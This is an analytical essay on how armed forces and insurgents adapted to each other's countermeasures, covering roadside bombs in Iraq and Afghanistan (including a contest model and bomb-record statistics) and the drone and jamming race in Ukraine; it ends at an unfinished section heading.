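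The best reply is that prices leave out much of what was at stake. An armoured truck that costs two thousand times as much as a bomb may still be worth buying if the soldiers inside survive, and the bomb's $265 price does not include the bomb-maker's risk of being captured or killed. Protection may also have kept American casualties low enough for the United States to stay in Iraq until the tribes changed sides, although nobody can test this.

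Carr adds that JIEDDO's mission was impossible, comparing it to ordering an agency to stop insurgents from using AK-47 rifles. He says the bomb lost its strategic influence in Iraq because the insurgency was defeated. That claim looks weaker now than it did in 2011, because by 2017, according to Shell, Islamic State was making improvised munitions on a nearly industrial scale.

The effort had real success in protecting soldiers. It failed to make insurgents stop using bombs, and if that was the aim, Shell's argument is hard to refute. JIEDDO's successor had the more modest task of helping the Pentagon "to prepare for and adapt to battlefield surprise".

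### What JIEDDO can take credit for

JIEDDO paid for tens of thousands of jammers, improved training, and gave small units intelligence they had not had before. Users of its intelligence centre generally told GAO that the centre was valuable. These efforts probably account for some of the fall in harm per attack and some of the rise in the find-and-clear rate.

JIEDDO's share of the credit for armour is less clear. Carr praises JIEDDO for the new mine-resistant vehicles and suggests at one point that it provided the money, but later says that its funds did not pay for them. Most of the money to buy them went through the separate MRAP task force. The vehicles' armour also reduced the harm from each bomb.

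It is even harder to credit JIEDDO with the fall in attacks after mid-2007. Its help against the networks may have contributed, but the surge and the tribes switching sides are at least as likely to have caused most of it. Representative Vic Snyder, who led the House inquiry, said in CBS News' *Anti-IED Fight Still Needs Work* that after this huge investment "we still can't say that the effort has been successful".

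## Afghanistan: what 94,679 bomb records show about the contest

Bombers also found ways around countermeasures that did not involve radio. Troops pushed mine rollers ahead of their trucks to set off pressure-plate bombs early, so that the blast would destroy only the roller. Bombers responded by placing the charge away from the plate, so that it exploded under the truck when the roller pressed the plate. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) dates this exchange to 2006 and 2007, citing a JIEDDO report.

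The coalition also sent large numbers of metal detectors to Afghanistan. The Taliban developed bombs with little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition deployed ground-penetrating radar, which can detect buried objects that are not made of metal.

Adjusting the tools could not have solved either problem. The roller still pressed the plate as it always had, and even a more sensitive metal detector cannot find a bomb that contains no metal. Neither tool was designed to counter the changes in the bombs, so the coalition had to bring in another tool or change how its troops drove and searched.

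Stories like these show that both sides adapted, but not which side gained over time. The metal-detector story looks like a coalition defeat if it ends in 2009 and a success if it ends in 2010. Trebbi and his co-authors, a team of economists and political scientists, studied declassified American records of individual bombs to find out which side gained, and also wrote a small mathematical model of the contest.

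### A model in which each side learns from the other

The model gives the insurgents a stock of attacking capability, AC, and the government side a stock of defensive capability, DF. AC stands for whatever makes a bomb more likely to work, and DF for armour, jammers, detectors and the skill to use them. The insurgents' chance of success in any period is

- AC / (AC + DF)

Gordon Tullock proposed this form in 1980, and economists often use it to model contests. If the insurgents have 5 units of capability and the government has 15, the insurgents succeed 25% of the time. If both sides double their capability, the success rate is still 25%, so both can invest heavily without changing it.

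Each stock changes from one period to the next:

- AC = α × (previous AC) + γ × (previous DF) + new investment by the insurgents
- DF = α × (previous DF) + ρ × (previous AC) + new investment by the government

Here α is the share of old capability that is still useful. The insurgents gain γ units of capability from each unit of defence they have already faced, and the government gains ρ from each unit of attack. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that neither side can keep its equipment secret, since people watching the road can see the troops' rollers and engineers can examine the bombs that troops find. A side that invests early therefore does better now but also helps its opponent improve.

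Trebbi and colleagues solved the model for two periods. Both sides start with no capability, have a fixed amount to invest, and take into account what the other will learn. The insurgents' success is the same in both periods only if

- ρ/γ = (government's resources / insurgents' resources)²

Suppose the insurgents have 10 units of resources and the government has 30. The ratio is 3 and its square is 9, so to keep the insurgents' success rate constant, the government has to learn nine times as much per unit of enemy investment, for example with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that old capability expires after one period (α = 0) and ignore interest. Each side then does best by investing half its resources in each period. In the first period, the insurgents invest 5 units against the government's 15 and succeed 25% of the time. In the second, the insurgents invest another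 5 and learn 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, for a total of 6.5, while the government invests another 15 and learns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, for a total of 19.5. The insurgents' success rate is 6.5/26, which is again 25%.

The square arises because the government has two disadvantages. It has three times as much capability as its enemy, so to keep that ratio it must gain three times as much from learning. It also has only a third as much enemy equipment to learn from.

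Surprisingly, if the government learns even faster relative to the insurgents than the formula requires, the insurgents' success rises over time. Suppose the insurgents learn nothing (γ = 0) while ρ stays at 0.9. They know the government will learn a lot from early bombs, so they invest only 4 units at first and 6 later. The insurgents learn nothing from the government's early investment, so the government invests slightly more than half its units, about 15.6, at the start. The insurgents succeed about 20% of the time in the first period and 25% in the second. Their first-period success is lower than before because they learn poorly, but their second-period success is unchanged because in this model it depends only on the two sides' resources.

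In the model, the success rate can stay flat even if the two sides learn at different speeds, and it can rise even if the insurgents learn slowly. The model's "resources" also cannot mean dollars. If the United States outspent the Taliban by a hundred to one, the model would put the Taliban's final success rate at about 1%, yet nearly half of the planted bombs in the records exploded. A dollar evidently bought the Taliban far more capability than it bought the coalition, and the study has no direct measure of either side's capability. The model shows how two growing stocks can produce a flat success rate, but it is little help in estimating how fast either side learned in Afghanistan.

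### How often planted bombs exploded

The records come from US Central Command and run from January 2006 to November 2014. Each gives the location to within several metres, the hour, and whether the bomb exploded. Of the 94,679 events, 36,681 were detonations, 43,420 were planted bombs that troops found and neutralised, and 14,578 were caches of bombs or bomb materials that troops found before anyone had planted them. Detonations made up about 39% of all events, or 46% if the caches are excluded.

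Trebbi and colleagues found no fall in the detonation rate. Using a simple linear model, they estimated a rise of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no change. They found a statistically significant rise with a logit model, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, and illustrated it as an increase from 37% in 2006 to 40% in 2014.

The two versions give similar estimates, since a rise of three percentage points in eight years is also about 0.4 points a year. They differ mainly in their margins of error. The linear version's wider margins are easier to trust because they allow for possible similarities between bombs in the same area. That version's most precise estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points over the whole period to a rise of about 5. Troops might therefore have become slightly better at finding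 planted bombs, but a large and steady national improvement is very unlikely.

The records omit bombs that exploded unnoticed and bombs that were never found. They also don't directly measure how well jammers worked, since blocked commands usually left no record. Trebbi and his co-authors expected the reporting of explosions to improve over the years, which would raise the recorded detonation rate even if the true rate did not rise. If reporting did improve, the coalition did somewhat better at clearing bombs than the flat recorded rate suggests.

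The rate did dip in winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan, probably including the most capable bomb-makers and the specialists who planted the bombs. This suggests that a bomb's chance of exploding depended a good deal on the skill of the people who made and planted it, although winter could also have affected how troops patrolled.

### Harm to coalition and Afghan forces

The second measure is how often explosions caused casualties. About 19% of the explosions killed someone and another 29% wounded someone. For coalition troops, the 2017 estimates imply that the share of explosions causing casualties rose slightly, from 30% in 2006 to 32.5% in 2014, though the rise is not statistically significant. Coalition armour improved a great deal in those years, so one would have expected a clear fall.

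The casualty rate across all targets rose steeply, mostly because the targets changed. From 2010 the bombs hit fewer coalition troops and more Afghans, who generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. Suppose 30% of explosions against coalition troops cause casualties and 75% of those against Afghans do. If the coalition's share of the explosions falls from 80% to 20%, the overall casualty rate rises from 39% to 66%, although neither force has become more vulnerable.

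Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) compared the forces in more detail in a conference version of the study. Coalition advisers accompanied some Afghan army units and brought sophisticated equipment. Other Afghan units and the Afghan police lacked this support and generally did not update their technology. The table combines the approximate casualty rates with the yearly trends from the conference version's linear model.

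| Force | Explosions that caused casualties | Estimated yearly change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | about 30% | +0.6 |
| Afghan army, with coalition support | about 50% | −1.4, not statistically significant |
| Afghan army, without support | about 75% | +1.3 |
| Afghan police | no separate figure | +2.1 |

Over the nine years, the estimate adds up to about 19 percentage points for the police and about 5 for coalition troops. If Taliban bombs were becoming more dangerous, one would expect this pattern, with the least harm to the forces that kept improving their defences. It is the study's best evidence that the coalition's spending achieved something.

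The comparison is not a fair test, however, because supported and unsupported units may have gone to different places and taken different risks. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that a late fall in casualties among supported Afghan units may reflect safer missions as foreign troops withdrew. Pickup trucks also differ from armoured vehicles in ways unrelated to updates.

The conference version also states that the probability of detonation rose for the Afghan forces that rarely updated their equipment. Its tables divide casualties by force, but not detonations. They probably could not do so reliably, because when troops clear a bomb before it explodes, nobody can be sure whom it would have hit. The claim about casualties therefore has much better support than the claim about detonations.

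### Two sets of figures that seem to conflict

Shell reported that the find-and-clear rate rose from 40% to 60%, which is hard to reconcile with a flat detonation rate. Part of the explanation is that his figures run from the wars' first months to 2011, whereas the bomb records start in January 2006, more than four years into the war in Afghanistan. Troops could have made most of their progress before then.

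The two sources may also use different denominators. Troops cleared 54% of the planted bombs in the records, or 61% if caches count as cleared bombs, which is very close to Shell's 60%. He does not say whether he included caches. If he did, the two sources agree on the clearance rate, and most of the improvement probably came before 2006. If he counted only planted bombs, his figure for 2011 is several points above the nine-year average, so the rate could have risen until 2011 and then fallen, which a straight line through the whole period would miss.

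The casualty figures also differ less than they seem to. Shell writes that the number of attacks needed to cause one casualty in Afghanistan fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, so each attack was doing more harm. The same war can produce both this rate and casualties in 30% of explosions. Of every 100 events in the records, about 39 are explosions, and about 16 of those are against coalition forces. If 30% of these 16 cause casualties, that makes roughly five harmful attacks. Trebbi and colleagues guess that such an attack harms about 1.5 soldiers, which gives a little over seven casualties, or one for every 14 events. The match with Shell's figures may be partly luck.

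Shell attributes the sharp rise in bomb casualties after 2010 to the surge of American troops, whose strategy required more patrols on foot. The later decline came largely from handing the fighting to Afghan forces. Attacks on those forces rose by 124% in 2012, while bombs' share of coalition casualties fell from 60% to 40%. Much of the danger had passed to Afghan troops, who had worse protection, so an analyst who looked only at American casualties in 2012 would have seen an improvement.

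### Wasted money, or running to stay level

Trebbi and colleagues conclude that insurgent learning kept pace with the coalition's investments. They acknowledge that the same flat line would appear if the investments had been useless. Telling the two apart would require data on when each countermeasure reached each unit and whether bombs became less effective there for a while. They tried for more than two years to have such data declassified, and confirmed that it was too sensitive to release. They assumed instead that spending on countermeasures rose steadily until the end of the conflict, which is doubtful for the last years, when foreign troops were leaving.

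The argument that countermeasures were not useless rests mainly on individual episodes. Canadian troops drove an armoured vehicle called the Nyala that at first seemed resistant to the usual bombs. When the Taliban saw this, they used larger charges, which could destroy it. As with the move away from radio triggers in Iraq, the bombers' response suggests that the countermeasure had worked. This reasoning is persuasive for the countermeasures that provoked a response, but it does not show that all of JIEDDO's many purchases were useful.

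In a student project, *Insurgent_Learning_Capstone*, Muthukrishnan (2019) reports that each new way of neutralising bombs raised the clearance rate at first, but that the gain then faded, as one would expect. This is weak evidence for such an important point, especially while the official records of countermeasures are still secret.

A third possibility is that armour made vehicles safer but more troops were on foot. The overall share of explosions that caused casualties could then have stayed at 30% even if the bombs had not improved. The regressions would not show this, because they separate coalition troops from Afghans but not soldiers on foot from soldiers in trucks. Shell's account of the surge makes this explanation plausible. The explanation does not cover the detonation rate, since armour does not affect whether a bomb explodes.

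The detonation rate could fall, as it did in Panjwai, a district west of Kandahar, where more than half of the planted bombs exploded in 2007 but only a quarter did by 2012 or 2013. Trebbi and colleagues attribute this to a combination of technology with foot patrols, development aid and work to win over the population. As in Iraq, people who had turned against the insurgents could tell troops where the bombs were. The clearance rate began improving several years before the number of attacks fell, so it would have been a better early sign of success.

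They picked Panjwai because people already regarded it as a success, so it is no guide to how often the approach works. The case does show that the measure can detect a real improvement. The bombs that exploded in Panjwai were at least as deadly as before, which fits the idea that informants helped troops avoid bombs but did not protect those who were hit.

### What the spending may have bought

Trebbi and colleagues made a rough estimate of the benefit, though they call their figures conjectures. They assumed that, without the coalition's investments, its casualty rate would have risen as fast as that of the Afghan police. On that assumption, 849 more attacks would have caused casualties. The investments cost at least $80 billion, or about $94 million for each such attack avoided. Valuing a soldier's life at about $10 million, they put the return at 10 to 15 cents on the dollar, depending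 on how many soldiers each attack would have harmed.

The published estimate of 849 harmful attacks avoided depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It counts only the increase in casualties that coalition troops avoided after 2006, and ignores how much safer they already were than Afghans in pickup trucks. About 15,500 of the explosions were against coalition forces. If 75% of these had caused casualties instead of 30%, there would have been about 7,000 more harmful attacks, eight times the published estimate. The true benefit could be several times 849, but 7,000 is too high as a measure of what the money bought, because coalition troops had some armour before 2006 and coalition and Afghan forces did different work.

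Other choices raise or lower the estimated return. The cost probably includes some equipment for Iraq, since the $50 billion that the study cites for armoured vehicles covered both wars. On the other hand, the calculation values every casualty as a death, although more explosions wounded people than killed them. It also leaves out bombs that troops found before they exploded, and any benefit to the coalition from being able to use the roads.

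The journal version, *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2020), keeps the main finding that neither detonation nor casualty rates declined. It moves the model, which the conference version had put in an appendix, back into the main text and adds material on what bombs and defences cost. War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025) makes much the same argument about cost as Shell and calls the countermeasures a "cost trap". The lack of decline is compatible with that view. But if bombs were improving, an army that stopped buying countermeasures would have saved money and lost more soldiers.

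### The shrinking intervals between fatal attacks

The detonation rate concerns individual bombs, so it does not show how often soldiers died. Neil Johnson and colleagues looked at the timing of deaths in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, published in Science in 2011. For each province in Afghanistan and Iraq, they measured the intervals between days on which insurgents killed coalition troops, and proposed that the intervals follow a simple curve:

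- τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the nth, and b is the escalation rate. If b is zero, fatal days keep coming at the same pace. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 4th interval is 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10. Engineers use the same form of curve to describe how factory workers get faster at a task with practice.

Johnson and his co-authors also reported that b was related to the first interval across provinces, so the first few fatal attacks gave some indication of the later pace. They explained the pattern as a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When the insurgents adapt faster than the troops, their lead grows and the intervals shrink.

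Much of this has simpler explanations. An unusually long first interval tends to give a steep curve even if the later intervals are ordinary, so some relationship between τ₁ and b would appear by chance. Fatal attacks also become more frequent when more troops arrive or start patrolling more dangerous districts, as they did in Afghanistan during the surge. The deaths also came from rifles and mortars as well as bombs.

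The curve and the flat detonation rate can both be right. If every planted bomb has the same chance of killing a soldier, doubling the number of bombs halves the average interval between fatal explosions, even with no change in the bombs or the defences.

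## Drones and jamming in Ukraine, where both sides update within weeks

In Ukraine, both armies fly large numbers of cheap drones and try to stop the other's, so each has to update its weapons and its defences at the same time, unlike in Iraq and Afghanistan, where one side had the bombs and the other had the jammers. Many of the drones are small quadcopters. Soldiers use some, such as the Chinese-made Mavic, to watch the enemy or drop grenades. A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries an explosive charge, and a pilot wearing video goggles steers it into the target. These drones normally receive commands and send back video by radio, so jamming either signal can ruin the flight.

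### From almost no jamming to seven modules

Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises an account by Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commanded a jamming company in a Ukrainian infantry brigade. His unit met hardly any jamming near Donetsk in late 2022, and one Mavic kept flying for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved further south to Huliaipole, where it lost three Mavics within two weeks to jamming and other causes. Later, near Bakhmut, crews often lost a drone on its first flight.

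Shutyi saw only a few parts of the front, but research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives a similar picture for 2023. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*, RUSI found at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, so the figure does not show how many the jammers brought down.

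Shutyi's brigade received its first jammers around September 2023. Infantry commanders saw no use for them and passed most to the reconnaissance platoons. In December, Russian FPV drones began attacking constantly, and 11 hit a single position in one day. Commanders then signed jammer request forms without reading them.

In early 2024 the jammers worked well, and drivers described enemy drones dropping to the ground in front of their trucks. But each module in a jammer covers only some radio frequencies, and the Russians kept switching their drones to others. By spring one module was no longer enough. A vehicle needed four or five by summer and seven by autumn, which was more than a pickup's generator could power. Infantry could barely carry the heavier kits.

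Defenders had to add hardware to their jammers to counter most of these moves, although the basic tool stayed the same. This took more effort than the moves themselves, since a drone-maker could fit one new radio while the defenders had to add a module to every jammer and keep all the old modules.

The radio links improved as well. Molloy interviewed 38 soldiers, manufacturers and specialists from Ukraine and Australia for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. One explained that early drones sent analogue video, which anyone with a suitable receiver could watch to see where the drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies are much harder to intercept. Yet *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen's account of visiting a Ukrainian workshop in January 2026, reports that analogue video still dominated at the front because it was cheaper and the picture reached the pilot with less delay.

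### Drones on a cable

On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Commands and video travelled through the cable. As with the command wires in Iraq, jammers had no radio signal to block, so new settings or extra modules could not help.

Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. The Ukrainians there depended on a single supply route, which the drones could watch and attack. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025 and lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, a ratio it calls unprecedented. The drones contributed to those losses, but the figure does not separate their effect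 from that of artillery, bombs and Russian ground attacks.

According to Molloy, Ukrainians copied the cable drone within a week of Beskrestnov's report. Equipping the army took far longer. The Atlantic Council says Ukraine caught up in mid-2025, more than a year later, when domestic production surged; within months the authorities had approved over 80 Ukrainian designs. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a cable drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. He said production of the cable grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. If he is right, Ukraine had the idea before Russia used it but lacked affordable cable.

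Soldiers had to destroy cable drones physically, often with hunting shotguns. The drones were easier to hit in the woods of Kursk, where pilots flew slowly to avoid snagging the cable. By May 2026 more than ten Ukrainian units had an automatic gun turret that detects and tracks an approaching drone and fires once an operator confirms, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. That was over two years after the first sighting of a cable drone, and those units are a small part of Ukraine's army.

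Jammers still had some use. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer manufacturer Kvertus, argued in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that cable drones had not replaced radio-controlled ones in 2025 because they cost more, carry a heavy spool and manoeuvre badly in towns. Filimonov sells jammers, but Schwennesen, who does not, also describes cable drones as a growing subset of the total. Shutyi expects jammers to become like helmets, which sometimes save a soldier but don't guarantee protection.

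### Target recognition and satellite links

A drone can also escape jamming if it no longer needs its pilot at the end of the flight. Molloy reports that makers have been adding software that guides the drone during the final approach, when jamming is often worst. Breaking the link to the pilot then no longer stops the attack. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, wrote that drone operators on both sides were at an early stage of using artificial intelligence. Filimonov wrote in January 2026 that drones that find and attack targets without an operator were being tested, but that nobody had yet mass-produced them.

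In late 2025, Russia began getting around the jammers in another way, by fitting cheap drones called Molniya with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Russia was using these drones to hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. On 1 February, at the Ukrainian government's request, SpaceX restricted the terminals in Ukraine, and within days only registered ones worked there. A Ukrainian brigade in the south then reported fewer Russian drone flights and assaults.

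Ukraine got this countermeasure about three months after the first Starlink-equipped Molniyas appeared, without building anything. But it depended on a private American company, and Russia still had other methods, such as passing signals from one long-range drone to the next. A Ukrainian commander thought Russia would need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink.

Ukraine's drones rely heavily on Starlink, and by July 2026 Russia had begun to jam it. Lebanon24's *بحليب مزّيف وأجهزة أخرى*, an Arabic summary of a Reuters report, says that each Russian system could disrupt the service over about 20 square kilometres and that Ukrainians had seen about ten such systems. One Ukrainian regiment helped destroy two, one of them within hours of its discovery. The regiment's drones then flew over the area without trouble.

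### Interceptor drones and faster targets

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Shooting them down with missiles is expensive. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price of a Patriot interceptor missile at more than $3 million, compared with about $2,500 for a Ukrainian interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that a pilot flies at the attacking drone.

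According to Molloy, a Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. In April, Brave1, the government body that funds and coordinates new defence technology, opened a competition for purpose-built interceptors. Defence24's *Race for the skies* reports that the interceptors had to catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making as many as 1,000 interceptors a day. In February 2026, two years after the first success, interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region.

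In May 2026 Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Molloy gives 92% for the same month. Russia then switched to jet-powered models. The older, propeller-driven Geran-2 reaches about 185 kilometres an hour, while the jet-powered Geran-4 can reach 500. Better piloting or new settings could not make most existing interceptors fast enough, so Ukraine needed a faster interceptor.

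Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* quotes a Ukrainian colonel who said that air defences had recorded about 180 jet drones in 2025. An engineer told the Kyiv Independent that the drones' slow introduction had given his team time to build faster prototypes. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, Censor.NET's summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian site Texty, counts 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. Texty blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate them, but the engineers had evidently seen the threat coming, so any failure was probably in ordering and building enough new interceptors before July.

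The first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August. Ukrainian officials said in early September that they were stopping about 60% of Russia's jet drones. By October the rate had risen to 77%, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, which relays reporting by Euronews and the Institute for the Study of War. It fell to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, when restrictions disrupted Starshield, an American military satellite service that many of the faster interceptors need.

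On 3 November Ukraine reported stopping 56 of 74 jet drones, or 76%, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones*. The count covers one day, and some drones were still in the air. Measured from July, the recovery took about three months and was only partial. Ukraine was still failing to stop roughly one jet drone in four, compared with about one in 20 of all drones when its success rate peaked in May.

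### Estimates of the cycle

Published estimates of how fast the two sides adapt vary a good deal. David Axe collected two in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA in early 2026. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave a third in his March 2024 statement to Congress, which Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
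| 2 weeks to 3 months | New drones and new defences against them, on both sides | Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst, in CEPA |
| Typically a few months, at times a few weeks | A change and the countermeasure to it | David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, in CEPA |
| About 2 weeks | A new weapon's peak, before countermeasures emerge | Daniel Patt, in Isegoria |
| 4 to 6 weeks | A major modification to a Ukrainian long-range drone | Molloy |
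| About 6 months | A Russian substitute for Starlink | A Ukrainian commander, in the Institute for the Study of War |

These estimates are informed judgements, and none comes with a list of dated changes that a reader could check. Patt's two weeks is how long an advantage lasts at its height, while Bendett's range is how long new equipment takes to develop. Much of the spread is probably due to the size of the change. Kirichenko's example of a cycle lasting only weeks is a Russian experiment with frequencies, which is much easier than replacing a satellite network.

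In Axe's own example, adapting took about two months. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which hid them from drones with ordinary cameras. Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to a large share of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe credits the thermal cameras, although an offensive can slow for many other reasons.

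Most of the estimates give little information about how long an ordinary brigade waits. Suppose Russia makes an important change every three months, a Ukrainian workshop devises an answer in two weeks, and most brigades receive it after six months. The brigade next to the workshop lacks a current answer about 16% of the time, but most of the others never have one, because Russia has changed again before each answer arrives. The cable drone was an extreme case, since it took one week to copy and more than a year to produce in quantity.

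Software updates can spread faster when the equipment is already in place. *Engines of war*, an Economist article, describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound. Its model can learn to recognise a new type of drone from a week of data, without anyone replacing the microphones. However, a jet drone may still be too fast to intercept, even if the network recognises it easily.

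### Ukrainian workshops and Russia's central system

In Ukraine, the work of adapting drones is spread across hundreds of companies and many military units. Just Security describes engineers who work alongside combat units, receive data from the fighting and return modified drones within weeks. Some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before using them. At the workshop Schwennesen visited, the engineers belonged to the combat unit and worked with private developers. They could hear about a problem from the pilots and change the next drone themselves.

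Brave1 gives this scattered effort some direction by offering grants, running competitions and introducing developers to the military. In the interceptor competition, it specified what the aircraft had to do and let dozens of companies and volunteer groups propose designs. The government could then buy the ones that worked, so a firm did not need to be a large defence contractor to take part.

Russia relies more on state companies and central direction. In 2023 RUSI wrote that Russia had persistently struggled to respond to new threats but had adapted over time. Schwennesen likewise concluded, partly from captured equipment, that Russia innovates more slowly but produces an idea in volume once it has been shown to work. The jet drones fit this description, with about 180 in all of 2025 and 1,500 in July 2026 alone.

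Other cases fit it badly. Russia used cable drones in large numbers well before Ukraine did, and its Starlink-equipped Molniya drones were in widespread use roughly two months after they first appeared. Stepanenko (2025) judged in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* that Russia's drone adaptations were giving it important advantages, including the ability to disrupt Ukrainian operations by striking targets a short distance behind the front.

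Much of Russia's newer work involves the Rubicon Center, which both obtains new drone technology and trains operators for combat. This brings developers and users closer together, much as a Ukrainian workshop does. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) found that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics. Russian forces were also systematically hunting Ukrainian drone pilots and jammers, because killing an experienced crew can slow Ukraine's adaptation more than defeating a drone.

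Ukrainian units also sometimes wait months for equipment that is outdated when it arrives, and the brigades that rework half their drones are partly making up for this. Nearly 89% of Ukrainian drone-makers depend on Chinese parts. But Ukraine makes 1,000 interceptors a day, which shows that it can produce a proven design in quantity.

The two sides therefore do differ, but less sharply than writers often suggest. The evidence is also uneven, because Western researchers can visit Ukrainian workshops but must judge Russian ones largely from wreckage, intercepted messages and propaganda videos.

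### Guided shells that lost their guidance

American satellite-guided weapons had no such workshops supporting them. Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers by GPS, with an inertial unit that tracks the shell's motion. In 2014 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found it 97% reliable, against a requirement of 90%. But GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out, or a transmitter can send false signals that make the shell miscalculate its position.

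A confidential Ukrainian study examined nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post, which drew on accounts in the New York Times and the Washington Post. At 55%, gunners need about two shells for each hit, and at 6% about 17. The data for the later months were incomplete, so the August figure is less certain. Even so, two artillery commanders said in a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024) that Ukraine had stopped using the weapons, which suggests that the fall was large.

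Patt told Congress that Excalibur's success rate had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks, whereas the Ukrainian figures show a decline over seven months. Both accounts end at 6% and may share a source. Patt may have been describing a sector where Russian jamming arrived early, but the Ukrainian study is the better guide because it gives dates and a sample. The claim that every new weapon stays at peak effectiveness for two weeks is a bold generalisation from a case whose timing is disputed.

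The makers responded slowly by Ukrainian standards. In May 2024, nine months after the rate reached 6%, officials in Kyiv were still urgently asking the Pentagon to help get upgrades from manufacturers, the Washington Post reported in a story carried by the Sun Journal. The same month, the US Air Force announced a contract for seekers that would let some of its guided bombs home in on jammers. A ground-launched glide bomb had also done badly in Ukraine after its introduction in early 2024. About a year later, in February 2025, Reuters reported that an upgraded version was ready to return.

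A brigade could fit a new radio to a drone, but it could not modify an American shell. Just Security notes that European and American contracts rarely allow users to modify equipment without the manufacturer's approval. Ukrainian gunners could instead fire ordinary shells and correct their aim using drones that showed where the shells landed, sometimes hitting a target with only a few rounds.

Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that jamming still played a significant role in June 2026 against weapons that combine satellite and inertial guidance, especially the GMLRS rockets that Ukraine fires near the front. The public evidence does not include a later series of hit rates, so it cannot show how much accuracy the upgrades restored.

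### Whether either side kept pace

RUSI estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. A Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut claimed 90%, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, but the unit was assessing its own performance. Neither figure isolates the effect of jamming, since terrain also blocks the signal.

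Such failure rates would be disastrous for an expensive missile, but an FPV drone costs only about $400. If 80% of them fail, Ukraine needs five for each one that gets through, at a total cost of about $2,000. Jamming can therefore stop most of the drones and still leave troops in great danger. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80% of both armies' casualties in 2025. Their share of damaged vehicles rose from about 40% in 2024 to between 60 and 70% in early 2025.

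The rise in damage from drones came partly from their growing numbers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that defenders on both sides were failing. Just Security reports that Ukraine made a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, while Molloy gives 4.5 million for 2025. With growth on that scale, drones could cause more harm every year even if jammers stopped a larger share of them. Shortages of artillery shells also increased the drones' share of the damage.

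The interception figures for long-range drones are more regular, but they come mainly from the Ukrainian military. It counts drones as "shot down or neutralised", and Russia sends cheap decoys along with the armed ones. Officials also do not always say what they are measuring. Ukraine's defence minister said the interception rate had doubled in the first four months of 2026, the Atlantic Council reported. If he meant the overall rate, and it ended that period above 90%, it must have started the year below 50%. He may have been counting only kills by interceptor drones.

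If the figures are accurate, the advantage in air defence shifts every few months. Ukraine had it in the spring of 2026, and Russia regained ground in the summer. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* puts interception of Geran-type drones at roughly 92% in June and 87% in July. The Kyiv Independent reports just under 6,000 launches of all types in June and just under 5,000 in July. If the interception rates applied to all types, about 480 drones escaped interception in June and 650 in July, an increase of about a third even though Russia launched fewer.

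## Equipment that reprograms itself during the mission

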